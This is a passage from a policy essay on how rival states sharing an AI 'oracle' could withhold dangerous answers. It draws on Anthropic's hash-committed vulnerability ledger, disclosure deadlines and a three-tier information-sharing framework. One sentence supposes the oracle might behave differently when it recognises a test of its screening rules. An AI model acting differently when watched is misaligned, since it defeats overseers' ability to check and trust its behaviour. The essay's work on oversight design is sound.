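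The code comes from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, whose output is usually written as 128 characters. Anyone can compute the code from the text almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its code, or to write a second text with the same code. Changing one comma in the text changes the whole code.

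For each flaw, Anthropic writes a file containing the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. It lists a hash of this file in the ledger. Until it has told the maintainers, outsiders see only the hash and a date. Once it has sent the report, it adds the severity ratings, the status and the date of discovery to the ledger. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the agreed period of secrecy ends.

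At that point Anthropic also publishes the file. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a reader can download the file, compute its code and compare that with the code in the ledger. If the codes match, Anthropic has not changed the file since it computed the ledger's code.

Anthropic never removes a code. If it withdraws a finding, or discovers that two findings are the same flaw, it marks the entry. This rule prevents the old trick of committing to several contradictory predictions and later opening only the one that came true, because readers of the ledger can count the unopened entries.

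An oracle making this kind of commitment would also need to add a long random string to each answer before computing the code, and reveal the string with the answer. Anthropic's files are long and hard to guess, but an oracle's answer might be a single word. Without the random string, an outsider could compute the codes for "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

### What immediate publication would have exposed

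As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of these. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic knew of fixes for 629.

If Anthropic had published each flaw on the day it reported it, attackers could have read nearly all 5,087 before a fix existed. On 2 November, 4,458 of them, or 88%, would still have had no known fix. The number still needing a fix may be lower, because maintainers might have repaired some flaws without saying so and some reports may be false alarms. But even if all 3,225 unchecked reports were false alarms, 1,233 flaws confirmed by a security firm would still have had no known fix. Many users may also not have installed the 629 available fixes.

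A shared record that published the oracle's answers immediately would expose more than this, because Anthropic reports only a fraction of the flaws its models find. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% of them real. The unreviewed ones may include a higher share of false alarms, since Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious.

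The queue is also growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May. Anthropic reported about 3,500 more over the next 164 days, or 21 a day. Maintainers are known to have made 629 fixes in total, which is fewer than four a day even if they made all of them in that period. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 23,019 candidates and calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through them at its pace until then. By November there were about 15,000 more candidates.

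Other people will find some of these flaws even if they are kept secret. At 15% a year, the lower rate from the 2017 browser study, others would find about 60 of the 4,458 in 30 days and about 175 in 90 days. Anthropic says rediscovery is becoming more common, so the true figures are probably higher. They would have to be far higher for immediate publication to look safer, because it gives attackers all 4,458.

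### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment proves what text its author held, and can prove when, but it doesn't prove that the author never used it. If Anthropic or one of its security firms had secretly used a flaw to break into a company, the code in the ledger would look the same. The maintainer who received the report could misuse it too.

Anthropic explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. Outsiders can therefore be sure only that a code existed by the time someone other than Anthropic saved a copy of the page. Members of an oracle body could solve this easily, since each would receive the code as soon as the oracle answered and keep its own copy.

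A ledger can also be incomplete. Garrity noticed that the ledger omitted a flaw Anthropic had already publicised when it announced the Mythos programme. Anthropic's November list does include that flaw, and the omission was probably an oversight, but the mathematics would not have revealed a deliberate one. The members of an oracle body could guard against such omissions by building the machine so that no answer leaves it until the code is in the record.

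With a commitment, the other members know that somebody holds a dangerous answer, roughly what it concerns and when they will see it. By our definition the advantage is no longer secret, but it is still an advantage, limited by the closing date.

### When the time runs out

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, previously gave makers 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 days to install it. Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (November 2026) that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix existed. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

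Her reasons are that attackers now find the same flaws sooner, and that AI lets them work out a flaw from its fix almost at once. The extra 30 days for installing a fix therefore gave users "a false sense of secrecy". She also rejects basing the period on how serious a flaw is, because that doesn't affect how soon attackers will find it.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced similar cuts, though the deadline still depends on severity. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, it falls from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also keeps a wait of about 30 days between a fix and publication of the full technical details. If Silvanovich is right about how fast attackers work, that wait protects users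 only from attackers who can't use a good AI model, and there are fewer of those every month.

If a deadline is too short for maintainers to fix a flaw, attackers learn about it while it still works. Software makers raised this with Google, and some also feared that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying, so Google is shortening it in stages. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure windows* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thinks maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". It also reports a count of 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

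A deadline is a weak guarantee, however, if the holder can move it. Garrity found ten flaws in June that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been the responsible choice for users, but in a body of rival states the same flexibility would let a member keep a useful flaw open for as long as it liked. Google Project Zero (2019) lists extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, which shows that exceptions can stay rare.

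Members of an oracle body should probably follow Google and set the same disclosure deadline for every software flaw, with no vote on whether to extend it. If the deadline doesn't depend on severity, nobody has a reason to exaggerate how severe a flaw is. Some repairs will take longer, as Anthropic accepts for critical infrastructure and for flaws in shared technical standards. In those cases, the members could name the affected product at the deadline, so that users can disconnect it, and give the maintainers a second deadline before publishing the details.

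### Who sorts the answers

A committee that read the answers to sort them would learn whatever it hid. The members can avoid this by sorting questions before the oracle answers them, which works for weapon designs and mostly for methods of building AI. It fails for the vaccine, where a harmless question has a dangerous answer.

The oracle could screen its own answers under rules the members had agreed, since we have assumed that it is truthful. It is the only possible screener that would learn nothing new from the answers. The members could not check a refusal without reading the withheld answer, but they could test how the oracle applied the rules by giving it several thousand old questions with well-known answers and seeing whether it would have withheld the ones they expected. A real oracle might behave differently when it recognised a test, and the members would then have to rely on human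 reviewers.

Officials and governments have reasons to withhold too much. An official who releases an answer that leads to a disaster will be blamed, but nobody will notice if an unnecessary refusal delays a cure. A member may also want to keep its own commercial questions closed and everyone else's open. If one member acting alone could withhold a class of answers that included the fertiliser catalyst, some member would soon claim that fertiliser was a matter of national security.

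Even an honest sorter would withhold more harmless answers than dangerous ones. Suppose the twenty members together ask 2,000 questions a day, and one answer in a thousand is dangerous. A sorter that catches 95% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would withhold about 42 answers a day, 40 of them harmless, and let through about 36 dangerous ones a year. Flagging more answers to catch those 36 would withhold many more harmless ones, so defining narrow classes of answers to withhold matters more than improving the sorter.

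A visible gap in the record also attracts attention. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google's Project Zero would publish the maker, the product and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. *Reporting Transparency* now lists these entries. Willis expected that this might draw more attention to unfixed flaws, but argued that nobody is surprised anymore to hear that a program has flaws. Anthropic's ledger instead hides the project's name until the end of the disclosure process, which gives attackers less information but leaves users without warning.

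For software, Google's version seems better, since attackers learn little from it and users can prepare. In biology, just knowing that an answer exists could be a serious hint. The members could make a closed entry less informative by applying the same rule to a whole class of answers. If every answer about server software stayed closed for 30 days, including the dull ones, readers would learn very little from seeing that an entry was closed.

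Sorting answers one at a time also misses the cases where several harmless answers add up to a dangerous one.

### A three-tier proposal from 2025

Governments have faced a smaller version of this sorting problem. The United Kingdom and the United States each have an AI safety institute (AISI), a public body that tests advanced AI, and both institutes belong to an international network. Thurnherr's paper is about which information the two should share with the other members.

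She assumes that sharing would do some good, then asks whether each kind of information might include sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak might help people build more capable AI or increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer", which the institutes should share by default. Standards for testing AI, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute fall in this tier. If the answers are unclear, the information is in a "Gray Area", and the institutes decide case by case. Detailed testing methods are one example, because a method for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities can help someone who wants to use them.

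The top tier, "High Trust", contains information that the institutes should not share with the network for now. It includes companies' model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, which could show others how to repeat the attacks. Thurnherr says the institutes might still share such information with particular trusted allies.

The default in favour of sharing and the frank middle tier would both suit an oracle body. But the two questions cover only what could go wrong if the information spread, not the power that remains with whoever keeps it. That is reasonable for a paper meant to serve the interests of the British and American institutes, but it is the wrong test for states that share control of one machine. The list of server flaws would go straight into the top tier, where one or two governments would hold it and pass it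 to their friends. For the members, that would recreate secret advantage, held by a group instead of a single state.

Thurnherr's framework also lets the side that holds the information sort it, and in the middle tier that side can decide according to its own domestic priorities. Members of an oracle body would need to agree on the rule in advance. Thurnherr says her categories are too broad and that future work should divide them further, and the members would have to do the same. "Ways of making a known pathogen spread more easily" might be narrow enough to serve as a class, but "biology" would be far too broad.

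### What a withheld class has to satisfy

The members could withhold a class of answers without recreating secret advantage if it met the following conditions.

1. **Members can describe it before anyone asks.** The oracle must be able to recognise the class by an agreed rule, without any official reading the answer. Weapon designs meet this condition easily. Science with good and harmful uses meets it only in part.

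2. **Nobody holds the answer who could use it against the others.** Either the oracle has refused everyone, or the holder is someone who can remove the danger, such as the software's maintainer or a member learning only about itself.

3. **If anybody does hold it, the others know.** A commitment goes into every member's copy of the record on the same day, with a date on which the answer opens unless there is an agreed reason, fixed beforehand, for a later one. Classes that the oracle refuses to everyone are different, since there is no text to open. There the refusal should stand until a large majority lifts it, because a ban on weapon designs that lapsed through an oversight would be worse than no ban.

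4. **The delay is long enough to be worth having.** Thirty days may be enough for the server flaws, but two months were far too short for Google's quantum circuits.

5. **The honest uses are worth less than the harm.** This rules out broad classes such as vaccines or chemistry, whatever a few answers inside them might do.

6. **The question stays visible to the members.** A government that keeps asking for a pathogen that spreads faster has given the other nineteen a warning, even though the oracle refused it every time. Showing the question may also give somebody an idea to try on their own AI, and for the most dangerous classes the members might show only the class and the name of the member that asked. The exception is a member asking about its own weak points, whose question should stay closed until it has had time to repair them.
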